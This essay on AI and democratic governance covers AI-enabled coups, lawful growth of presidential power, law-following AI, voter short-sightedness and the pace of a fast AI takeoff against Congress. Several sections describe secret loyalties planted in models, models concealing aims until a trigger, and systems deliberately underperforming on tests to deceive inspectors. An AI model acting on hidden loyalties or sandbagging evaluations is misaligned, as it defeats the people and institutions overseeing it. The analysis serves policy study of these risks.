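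In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). An appeals court will rule on that case on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). In a separate case, he received 30 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, and an appeals court cut that to 23 years on 4 December 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

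The sentences for his subordinates may matter more for the future, because they give South Korean officials who receive similar orders a good reason to stall. An appeals court sentenced the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, to nine years in prison. He had arranged for the official in charge of exit bans to report to work and had asked the head of the prison service how much room the prisons had (The Korea Times, *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years*, 2026).

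American law would make such prosecutions harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity for their official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Stopping an American coup would therefore depend mainly on people refusing to take part for reasons other than fear of a trial.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

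Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a leader do without human supporters altogether. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, along with robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, they thought such systems did not yet exist but might within five or ten years.

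A head of government's most direct route to a coup would probably be an AI workforce that obeys one person. This seems unlikely by default, because officials and journalists would examine any system that a government gave to its army. But the leader has a legitimate claim to obedience, which makes it hard to say where obedience should stop. For example, developers might train military robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without specifying which takes priority. Nobody would notice this gap in ordinary times, because the two would rarely conflict. A war could also push a government to deploy the robots before testing them properly.

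People have reasons to disobey orders, and a machine lacks these reasons unless someone builds in a substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American civil servants are legally protected if they refuse to break the law, may be prosecuted under a later president if they do break it, and have their own moral and political views. Davidson adds that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

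Copies of one AI model also tend to make the same decisions. Any one of 10,000 soldiers might hesitate to carry out an illegal order, but 10,000 robots running the same model may all obey if one does. If the developers have trained the model well, every copy will refuse, which would be more reliable than the paratroopers were in Seoul, but if they have trained it badly, no copy will refuse.

A leader might not need AI systems that obey openly. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal their aims until a certain moment. Davidson and his co-authors think it would be very difficult to corrupt a prominent model unnoticed today, because the work would involve many people. That protection would weaken if AI systems took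 over most of the research, since one executive could then give the instructions alone. The corrupted systems might also help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, so systems an army bought years later could already have it.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If every party, agency and company had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check. But developers are least likely to release the most dangerous abilities, and senior people may demand access to them on grounds of national security. A leader with far better advice than his opponents could outmanoeuvre them in court, in elections and within his own party. He could also ask his AI advisers whether the army's systems would obey him in a crisis. Today, a plotter can find out whether the army would obey him only by approaching officers who might report him.

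### What a government monopoly would change

Monopoly control would make it more dangerous for a head of government to seek the AI systems' loyalty, secretly or openly, because the same person would command both the army and the project that supplies it. Davidson and his co-authors count a supplier's terms, like the two that Anthropic defended in 2026, among the safeguards that a government cannot change on its own. If officials ran the project, there would be no supplier to set terms, and the engineers would receive the president's wishes as instructions from their employer.

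Secret loyalties are harder to assess. A government laboratory could vet its staff more strictly than a company does, and a single project would have fewer executives who could corrupt a model. But an army that buys from several developers can use one company's systems to test another's. Under a monopoly, the people who built the leading systems might be the only ones skilled enough to inspect them.

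A single project would most change who has access to the best AI. While rival developers are only a few months apart, a president who misused one company's model would soon face opponents with an equally good one. Davidson and his co-authors think a government that centralised development could gain a lead of many years. They advise governments not to centralise unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

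The project's director, rather than the president, could be the one who seizes power. In one scenario, the US government merges all frontier AI development into a project under a director, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they develop. When the president moves towards a war that Reeves opposes, the army's robots turn out to be loyal to him. The scenario is fictional and assumes that nobody checks on Reeves for years, but it shows why an elected leader should also want limits on the project. A president who insists on giving the director unlimited authority so that the project can move faster may make it possible for the director to replace her.

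### Power that a president could gain lawfully

A president could also become far more powerful without giving any illegal orders. Rozenshtein calls the result the "unitary artificial executive". The name comes from unitary executive theory, which holds that the US constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone in the executive branch. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but no president could in practice direct nearly three million employees. When Dwight Eisenhower won the 1952 election, Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would give orders and nothing would happen.

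Rozenshtein thinks AI could make the orders work. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and proposal in the government. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely. The model would predict the president's opinion on the rest, including wetland permits and organic food labels. The Trump administration took a small step in this direction in 2025. Its Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning, and later used AI to judge whether their work was essential.

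Other changes would give the president more ways to use this control. More than 40 national emergencies are in force in the United States, and courts usually defer to presidents who invoke one, though the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not take over the steel mills. Past crises tended to end, but attacks that use AI might never stop, so the emergency might not end either. Congress also set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would have time only for serious cases. An AI system that found every expired visa and opened a case against each holder would apply the law as written, but far more harshly than Congress intended.

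Rozenshtein also expects presidents to use AI for persuasion. The constitution does not limit the government's own speech, so a president could send every citizen an endless stream of personalised messages. Rozenshtein even imagines the White House persuading social media companies to hide news of court rulings. The legal basis for this is weaker than he suggests, because the Supreme Court has held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

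Rozenshtein warns of a constitutional autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code". The Korean soldiers could stall because their orders were illegal, but an official who stalls a lawful order from an elected president is frustrating the voters as well as the president. Many people would say that AI that carries out the order faithfully makes government more democratic. Rozenshtein answers that delay, expert dissent and independent civil servants help protect a country from tyranny. He is probably right about the danger, but the same delays obstruct presidents who have done nothing wrong.

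Elections would still take place, and a new president could switch the system off, but she would also have a strong incentive to retrain it on her own speeches instead. An elected leader who used such powers to weaken the courts or tilt the elections would be carrying out an executive takeover. These takeovers usually happen gradually, without a sudden event like the 2024 declaration of martial law in Seoul.

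One of Rozenshtein's examples counts against his argument. A military AI system detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid before dawn and launches a counterattack within a second, and the president learns about it at breakfast. The executive branch becomes more powerful here, but the president has less control over it.

### How real the danger is in 2026

Rozenshtein thinks that today's AI systems, or those of the next few years, could bring about all of the lawful changes. A coup that relied entirely on machines would need much more advanced technology. An AI-controlled F-16 has held its own against human pilots in mock dogfights, but no country has replaced its infantry with robots. A president who wanted to occupy the Capitol would still need soldiers.

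AI could already do more of the office work involved in seizing power. The Korean justice minister had to ask the prison service how much space it had, and that question helped to convict him. An AI system with access to prison records could have answered him without alerting anyone. Anthropic also let only selected organisations use Mythos to look for software flaws, which briefly gave a few people an ability that everyone else lacked. That ability falls far short of controlling an army, and such an advantage would probably last only until a rival caught up.

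A robot army would also be hard to build in secret, because Congress would have to pay for it, factories would have to make it, and officers would have to train alongside it for years. This is a strong objection to the more dramatic scenarios, at least while people still do most of the work in factories. Davidson replies that a plotter needs to control only part of the army. He thinks a tenth of an automated force could be enough if the rest did nothing during the confusion.

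Company leaders pose some of the same danger. Davidson and his co-authors think they are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, because they have great power within their companies and few outsiders see what they do there. But a chief executive would have to hide a plot from a government that could arrest him, while a president already commands the army and has lawful reasons to demand obedience from its machines. Government control of the leading AI project would remove the chief executive's opportunity, but it would give the president many of his powers over the technology in addition to her own. If coups were the only risk, a country with working courts and several competing developers might therefore be safer leaving the laboratories in private hands.

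Rivals within the government are more likely to notice a plot that needs many people. Before declaring martial law in South Korea, President Yoon had to sound out ministers and generals for months, and two of them objected. The secret was hard to keep. Rumours reached the opposition three months before the decree, although his office denied them and they did not stop him. A leader who relied on AI would have fewer people to sound out.

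The defence department, the intelligence agencies and the legislature would all have reasons to check whether the project's systems were loyal to a particular person. To check properly, they would need access to the models' inner workings, training data and development records. They would also need testing tools that could keep up with the project's own, because a system with a hidden loyalty might deliberately do badly in tests so that inspectors underestimated it. Even inspectors from a rival agency would be of little use if they had to rely on the project's software to detect this.

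### AI that refuses illegal orders

The main technical response to these dangers is law-following AI, an idea O'Keefe has developed with several co-authors. Developers would train government systems to obey lawful instructions and refuse illegal ones, whoever gave them. This would restore some of the resistance that is lost when machines replace officials, without depending on anyone's courage.

The Korean case suggests it would help more with the orders that followed the decree than with the decree itself. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, so an AI system would have had to judge whether there was a real emergency and whether the cabinet had properly discussed the decree. Official documents might have misled it, since Yoon later falsified the proclamation to cover up the missing discussion. The later orders were easier to judge. Korean law forbids the arrest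 of Assembly members under martial law unless they are caught committing a crime, and no reading of the constitution allows soldiers to drag legislators out of a vote. A system that was unsure about the decree at 22:27 could still have refused those orders at 00:50.

American law has fewer clear lines of this kind. The Insurrection Act, for example, gives presidents wide discretion to use troops at home. Someone would have to decide what the law meant in doubtful cases. If the system follows the executive branch's own lawyers, a president can appoint lawyers who approve what he wants. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Justice Department office that writes these opinions. Waiting for a final court ruling would often take too long, since even the Korean court took 111 days when it hurried.

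O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether engineers could build government AI that complies automatically with court orders. This could be valuable in the United States, where the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department and so, ultimately, for the president. A judge could halt an illegal operation without anyone's help. But she could also stop the army's machines in the middle of a war, and a foreign government would have a strong motive to forge her order.

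The model could also judge orders for itself, but generals have reason to worry that an enemy who knew a weapon refused certain orders could try to trick it into refusing at the wrong moment. A system that obeyed every lawful order would meet the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", which Anthropic resisted, but the dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful.

Refusal may not be enough. In Seoul, it helped that many soldiers did very little, because the Assembly only needed time to vote. But in Davidson's example of a divided robot army, the plotter wins because some of the machines do nothing. Preventing that might require robots to fight to defend the constitution, and few people would want to instruct them to do so while their judgement of the law was still uncertain. It may be safer to divide command of the machines from the start. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that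 no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use systems from more than one developer.

Law-following AI would also do little to limit the lawful growth of presidential power. A system that obeyed the law perfectly would still open a case against every holder of an expired visa if the president asked. To prevent this, Congress would have to change the law or itself decide which AI systems the government may use.

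The hardest problem is that a model's respect for the law comes from its training, and whoever controls the project can always order a new version trained without it. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but still think they are worth having. Some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance, and removing a well-known protection would alarm other powerful people. This second reason holds only if someone outside the leader's control can see the change and object.

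Under a government monopoly, the engineers the president asked to make the change might be the last people who could refuse. The Korean commanders received their order with the crowd in front of them and the Assembly about to vote, so its meaning was hard to mistake. But an engineer might receive the order a year before any crisis, as a routine request to make the system follow instructions more reliably.

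## Do elections and party conflict produce good long-term decisions about AI?

Even a president who never considers a coup, and whose AI systems all obey the law, can make bad decisions about the project. She might launch a new system before engineers finish testing it because an election is three weeks away. Accountability would correct her only if the people holding her accountable had good judgment. Voters matter most because legislators also depend on them, and political scientists have long suspected that voters judge policies badly when the burdens come now and the benefits come later.

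Caution about AI looks like a policy of this kind. Suppose that launching a system today carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that six more months of work would cut the risk to 2%. Out of 100 such cases, an immediate launch would go well in 90, and disaster would happen despite the delay in two. The delay would help only in the other eight, and voters wouldn't see the disasters it prevented. In all 100 cases, they would notice six months without the system's benefits. The president also has at most four years before the next election, so if the delay helps, a successor may get the credit.

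### What voters rewarded after floods and storms

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the results.

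Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there. On average, $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. They found no detectable gain in votes from spending on disaster preparedness, though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent far more on relief, which won votes, than on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

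The data don't support the explanation that voters have short memories, because relief spending in the last year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending over three years. Voters crediting the wrong president doesn't explain the result either, since preparedness projects that began and ended within one term also won no votes. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. AI safety doesn't give anyone a direct payment, so on this evidence it would win few votes. One weakness of the study is that preparedness spending never reached $2 a person over three years, apart from grants to fire departments after the attacks of September 2001, so voters had little to notice.

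Later research suggests that voters support disaster prevention more than their votes imply. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first. Respondents preferred prevention by 69% to 20%, and so did majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted the government. Hearing the arguments for relief changed the results only a little. People may give nobler answers in surveys than when they vote, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. They suspect that politicians get little credit for prevention because voters rarely hear about it.

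Voters may also doubt that preparation works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates for parliament. Respondents gave candidates more credit for relief efforts than for efforts to prepare. But when he told them whether the efforts had succeeded, they valued successful preparation about as much as successful relief. A president who has delayed an AI system can't prove that the delay worked in the way a Malawian politician can point to a dam that held. She could publish test results in which the system blacked out a region, but not if the project were secret.

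A disaster can make voters care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions were not identical, but the fall is large. Healy and Malhotra contrast this with the government's heavy spending after September 2001 on airport security, which every passenger can see. A serious AI accident might therefore lead to strict, visible rules against a repeat, while less familiar dangers get little attention.

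### When elected governments have paid early

Democracies sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades away. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when they do this. He argues that a government has to overcome three obstacles. Voters give politics little attention and may notice only the cost, which makes the policy an electoral risk. The distant effects are hard to predict. Interest groups would usually rather fight for a larger share of today's money than give some of it up for later.

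Governments may delay long-term reforms until a crisis is close. Congress reformed Social Security in 1983, when the fund was only months from being unable to pay full pensions, and Jacobs calls this reform "investment as last resort". Leaders of both parties backed the deal, so neither party could easily campaign against it, and the rise in the retirement age affected only people who were still years from retiring. Canada's federal and provincial governments acted earlier, sharply raising pension contributions in the late 1990s although the fund would have lasted until about 2015. They gave the money to a board that invests it independently of politicians.

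AI is a harder case than pensions, mainly because its future is harder to predict. An actuary can estimate the number of pensioners in 2050 fairly well, since nearly all of them have already been born. Experts on AI disagree about whether even the next two years will bring a fast takeoff or a slowdown, so a politician who asks voters to accept a delay can't show them a date by which it will be needed, as a pension reformer can show them when the money runs out. The pension cases do suggest that leaders find it easier to impose costs when both parties share the blame. They also show that democracies differ, and a later article, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs 2016), stresses how much they vary in their willingness to invest in the future. Electing a government therefore doesn't by itself make a country's policy short-sighted.

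### How AI rules changed with the president

American political parties have found it difficult to share the blame for AI policy. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, calling it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months, which left little time to learn whether it worked.

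In December 2025, Trump also signed an order to discourage states from making their own AI rules. The day before, he had said his administration was committed to "total dominance in technology" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later he set up the voluntary scheme for early access, and federal officials were again looking at models before release.

This last change may show a democracy correcting its mistakes. By June 2026 Anthropic had built Mythos, and the president had seen what it could do to other people's software, which gave him good reason to reconsider. But he restored only part of what he had abolished, since companies could refuse to participate. He also seems to have repealed the original order more because of who had signed it than because of any evidence about its effects.

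Parties can keep reversing each other's policies for decades, as American policy on abortion and foreign aid shows. In 1984 Ronald Reagan stopped US family planning aid to foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion. Since then, every change of party in the White House has reversed the rule, six times in all. Aid organisations have adapted, with some harm to their patients. Adapting might be harder for an AI project, because a policy of caution can fail if even one president is reckless.

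A government project that lasted several terms would probably face such changes. The White House changed parties at each of the last three presidential elections. If each future election had an even chance of changing the party in power, a project that ran through three elections would have a one in eight chance of staying under one party. Each new president could appoint a new director, end research that the last one had started, and drop tests that had delayed a launch. A secret laboratory could also drop an internal safety rule without the public argument that was possible over the repeal of Biden's order, which outsiders could read.

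Merging the AI companies under government control would end the race between them, but it could start a new one between Democrats and Republicans. A governing party that lost an election would have to hand the world's most powerful AI systems to its opponents. A president who lost in early November would keep control for about 11 weeks, and might be tempted to release a system before leaving office or to change whom it obeys.

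Laws are harder to reverse than presidential orders. The 1983 Social Security reform is still in force more than 40 years later, though the White House has changed parties six times since. Congress could require by law that every large model pass a safety test before anyone uses it. However, a law that specified exactly what to test would soon be out of date, and if Congress left the details to an agency, the president would choose its head. Congress might do best to write into law the parts that are unlikely to change, such as the duty to test and the power of an independent body to see the results.

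The parties have not yet taken fixed positions on AI. A reporter interviewed in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* said you cannot predict politicians' views on AI from how liberal or conservative they are, as you can with abortion. Republicans talk more about beating China, while Democrats are generally more negative about the technology. In September 2026, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senator Ted Cruz both hoped to advance a bill that would make developers test models with government experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. There may still be time for the kind of joint deal that saved American pensions, but the article reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass anything. Once one party finds that the issue wins elections, the other may feel obliged to take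 the opposite side.

### What the 2026 elections decided about AI

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to the news agency AP, voters were angriest about high prices, the Iran war and government corruption. In its survey of voters, about half said the cost of living and corruption were crucial to their vote. Fewer said the same about the war, immigration enforcement or AI data centres.

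How much AI appeared to matter to voters depended on how the pollster asked. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. Both results can be true, because a voter who is worried about her electricity bill and blames data centres for it may say that prices decided her vote and also that data centres mattered a lot.

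The results were clearer on local questions, where the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests. Opinion had moved quickly, since a September 2025 poll had found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). But these results are weaker evidence about AI than the count suggests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

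People also objected for many reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,000 adults in August, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life nearby and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

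The new Congress has at most a vague mandate on AI. None of these measures let voters decide whether the government should license training runs, let alone run its own laboratory. A local ban may not slow AI if the company builds elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that voters were not angry about one specific thing AI was doing but felt that "the world was spinning faster". Legislators could respond with a strict safety law, help with electricity bills or a ban on new buildings, and claim the same voters' support for any of them.

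Industry money had less effect than many people expected. The two largest AI networks of super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, which concluded that the industry held back once it saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become. Its money did help defeat one candidate it targeted. Supporters of stricter rules also have rich donors, and industry groups' spending sometimes cancelled out, Hindustan Times reported.

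The money may still matter in the new Congress. Few voters turn out in primaries, so advertising can have more effect there than in November. Legislators who saw the industry target a colleague may also be more careful about AI. Because few voters rank it as their top issue, a legislator will rarely lose a general election for failing to pass an AI bill, but could lose a primary over one.

### The president's veto

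The largest obstacle to a strong AI law is Trump's veto. AP reported that he vowed to veto the Democrats' bills, though *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reports that he has also promised to work with them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about a quarter of Republican senators and more than a fifth of Republican representatives would have to join them.

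Voters cannot punish Trump for an unpopular veto on AI either, because the constitution bars him from a third term. They could punish the next Republican candidate, but only in November 2028 and in an election about many other things, so a veto would be fairly safe for Trump.

Congress can still act, and Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft. Legislators could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto, or refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they think are dangerous. He does not expect any of this to be enough. He thinks it would take another frightening incident to change Trump's mind or win over enough Republicans, the same pattern as with the New Orleans flood defences.

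### Would voters hold back a government that wanted to race?

American voters seem to be more cautious about AI than their government. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters, but other surveys have found similar views. In February and March 2026, 65% of the 1,330 people surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

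These polls weaken the usual argument about short-sighted voters, which assumes that the benefits of AI come at once and the dangers later. Many Americans already notice higher bills and worry about their jobs, while the promised cures for diseases are still some way off. A voter who thought only about next year might therefore want AI development to slow down. The president who wants to switch on her grid defence system three weeks before an election might even lose votes by launching it.

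The public's caution may not last, though. In September 1945, most Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret of the atomic bomb to itself, and a confrontation with China might make them want the strongest AI as soon as possible. If a government project earned large profits, paying every citizen a yearly dividend would be one of the more attractive ways to share the gains from AI, but it could also weaken public caution. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward direct payments of this kind, and a president who paused the project for safety reasons would be cutting people's income.

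Cautious voters can also judge badly. A voter who wants AI to go slower may have no view on whether a particular model needs six more months of testing, and she might oppose a system that would make the country safer. Voters are probably better at setting a general direction than at choosing between technical plans. But a government can ignore that direction if hardly anyone votes on the issue. Trump resisted binding rules throughout 2026, although most of his party's voters told pollsters they wanted more regulation.

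### Do dictatorships plan further ahead?

People who have lost faith in elections sometimes point to governments that don't hold them, because a dictator who expects to rule for decades can wait for results. China's leaders have supported solar panels and batteries for many years, while American support for clean energy has risen and fallen with the party in power.

But many dictators don't expect to rule for decades. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that an insecure autocrat has good reason to take what he can now, since he may be overthrown before any investment pays off. Even secure dictators can persist with a mistake, because few people dare to tell them about it. China began its one-child policy around 1980 and kept it until 2015, long after demographers had warned that the country would run short of young workers. A free press and an opposition party would probably have raised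 the problem sooner.

In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), the philosopher Roman Krznaric compared countries on an index of environmental, social and economic measures that affect future generations. Democracies scored better on average than autocracies. Democracies also tend to be richer, which makes it easier to pay for schools and clean energy, so the index doesn't prove that elections help. But it does make it hard to argue that abolishing elections would improve a country's long-term policy, including on AI.

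### Speaking for people who cannot vote yet

Most of the people advanced AI may affect have not been born, so they cannot vote. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose several ways to represent them. Governments would set up research bodies to study the distant future and would have to publish the expected long-term effects of proposed laws. Citizens chosen by lot would meet in "futures assemblies" to recommend policy on behalf of later generations. The boldest proposal is a separate house of the legislature to protect future people.

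These reforms would address parts of the problem that elections handle badly. The president could use a published forecast of a delay's benefits to justify the delay to voters. Citizens chosen by lot don't run for office, so they could recommend an unpopular delay without worrying about the next election or an industry super PAC.

But future people cannot say what they want or dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong, and people on both sides of the AI debate already claim to speak for them. Some say a reckless project could kill everyone and leave no future generations, while others say each year of delay postpones cures and wealth that all later generations would enjoy. A house for future people would have to settle that argument much as everyone else does, by weighing uncertain forecasts.

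Such institutions also depend on the politicians they are supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it comment on bills and ask for time to study them. Members came to resent the delays and the cost. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, they did not appoint another, and they later abolished the post. Hungary set up a similar commissioner in 2008 but merged the office into the general ombudsman's a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block their decisions. An office with that little power may last longer, but a president in a hurry to launch an AI system could ignore its advice.

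## Can democratic deliberation keep pace with a fast AI takeoff?

The president who wants to switch on her grid defence system within three weeks is moving fast for ordinary politics. In a fast takeoff, the project might be able to replace that system with a much stronger one in that time. Even well-informed legislators with good judgment could fail to control the project if they needed two months to pass a law. How serious this problem is depends on how fast AI could improve and how fast a democracy can decide when it has to.

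### How fast AI might improve

Most predictions of a fast takeoff are about software. A developer with a fixed number of chips can still build better AI by finding better training methods. If AI systems do this research, each improvement gives the developer better researchers, but the easiest ideas also run out. Researchers describe this balance with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and never has to wait for chips, progress speeds up when r is 2, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 71% as long as the one before, and slows down when r is 0.5, with each doubling taking twice as long.

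Taken literally, an r of 2 means that if the first doubling took six months, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 21 months. Software can't improve for ever, so the forecast depends heavily on where the improvement stops. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines guesses about r, this limit and how much AI would speed up research at the start. It estimates that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Davidson later accepted a critic's point that the guess about the limit was especially speculative, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

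The best evidence about the present comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Its main measure was an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors. Its researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant.

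The doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour inside the company, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from training compute, which had not sped up, so research methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied the labour by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, when asked how much more productive AI made them. Cotra compares this to living through ten days for every day outside. If a committee gave such a laboratory two weeks to prepare for a hearing, the laboratory could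 do about 20 weeks' worth of research labour in that time.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cited some slower, tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

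There are good reasons to doubt the faster forecasts. METR thought the true acceleration factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures since 2023, but several curves fit the data about equally well and imply very different futures.

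Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He may be right, but without that evidence legislators have to plan for a takeoff using a number they cannot examine.

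### How fast Congress has moved

Congress can act quickly when its members are frightened. On 20 September 2008, five days after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell sharply. President George W. Bush signed a revised version on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request. He had signed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislatures are fastest when the question is simple. South Korea's National Assembly voted down martial law less than three hours after the president declared it.

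If a takeoff fit three years of progress into four months, AI would improve nine times as fast as before. In each month that Congress spent deliberating, AI would make as much progress as it used to make in nine. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but a ninefold speedup is within the range of two to 20 times that AI researchers gave in interviews described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The table compares the ninefold speedup with METR's estimate for 2026.

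| Process | Time taken | Progress at the old pace, if AI improves twice as fast | Progress at the old pace, if AI improves nine times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue of 2008, from proposal to law | 13 days | 4 weeks | 4 months |
| Anthropic's first court order against the government | 27 days | 8 weeks | 8 months |
| Patriot Act, from attacks to law | 45 days | 3 months | 13 months |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 23 months |
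| Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 5 months | 10 months | 3 years 9 months |

If AI progressed at twice the old pace, Congress could probably cope. A law that took as long as the Patriot Act would be slightly out of date when it passed, as laws about technology usually are. At nine times the old pace, the same law would cover systems that were a year behind by the time the president signed it. A citizens' assembly like Ireland's, in which 99 citizens met over five weekends, would finish after the takeoff was over.

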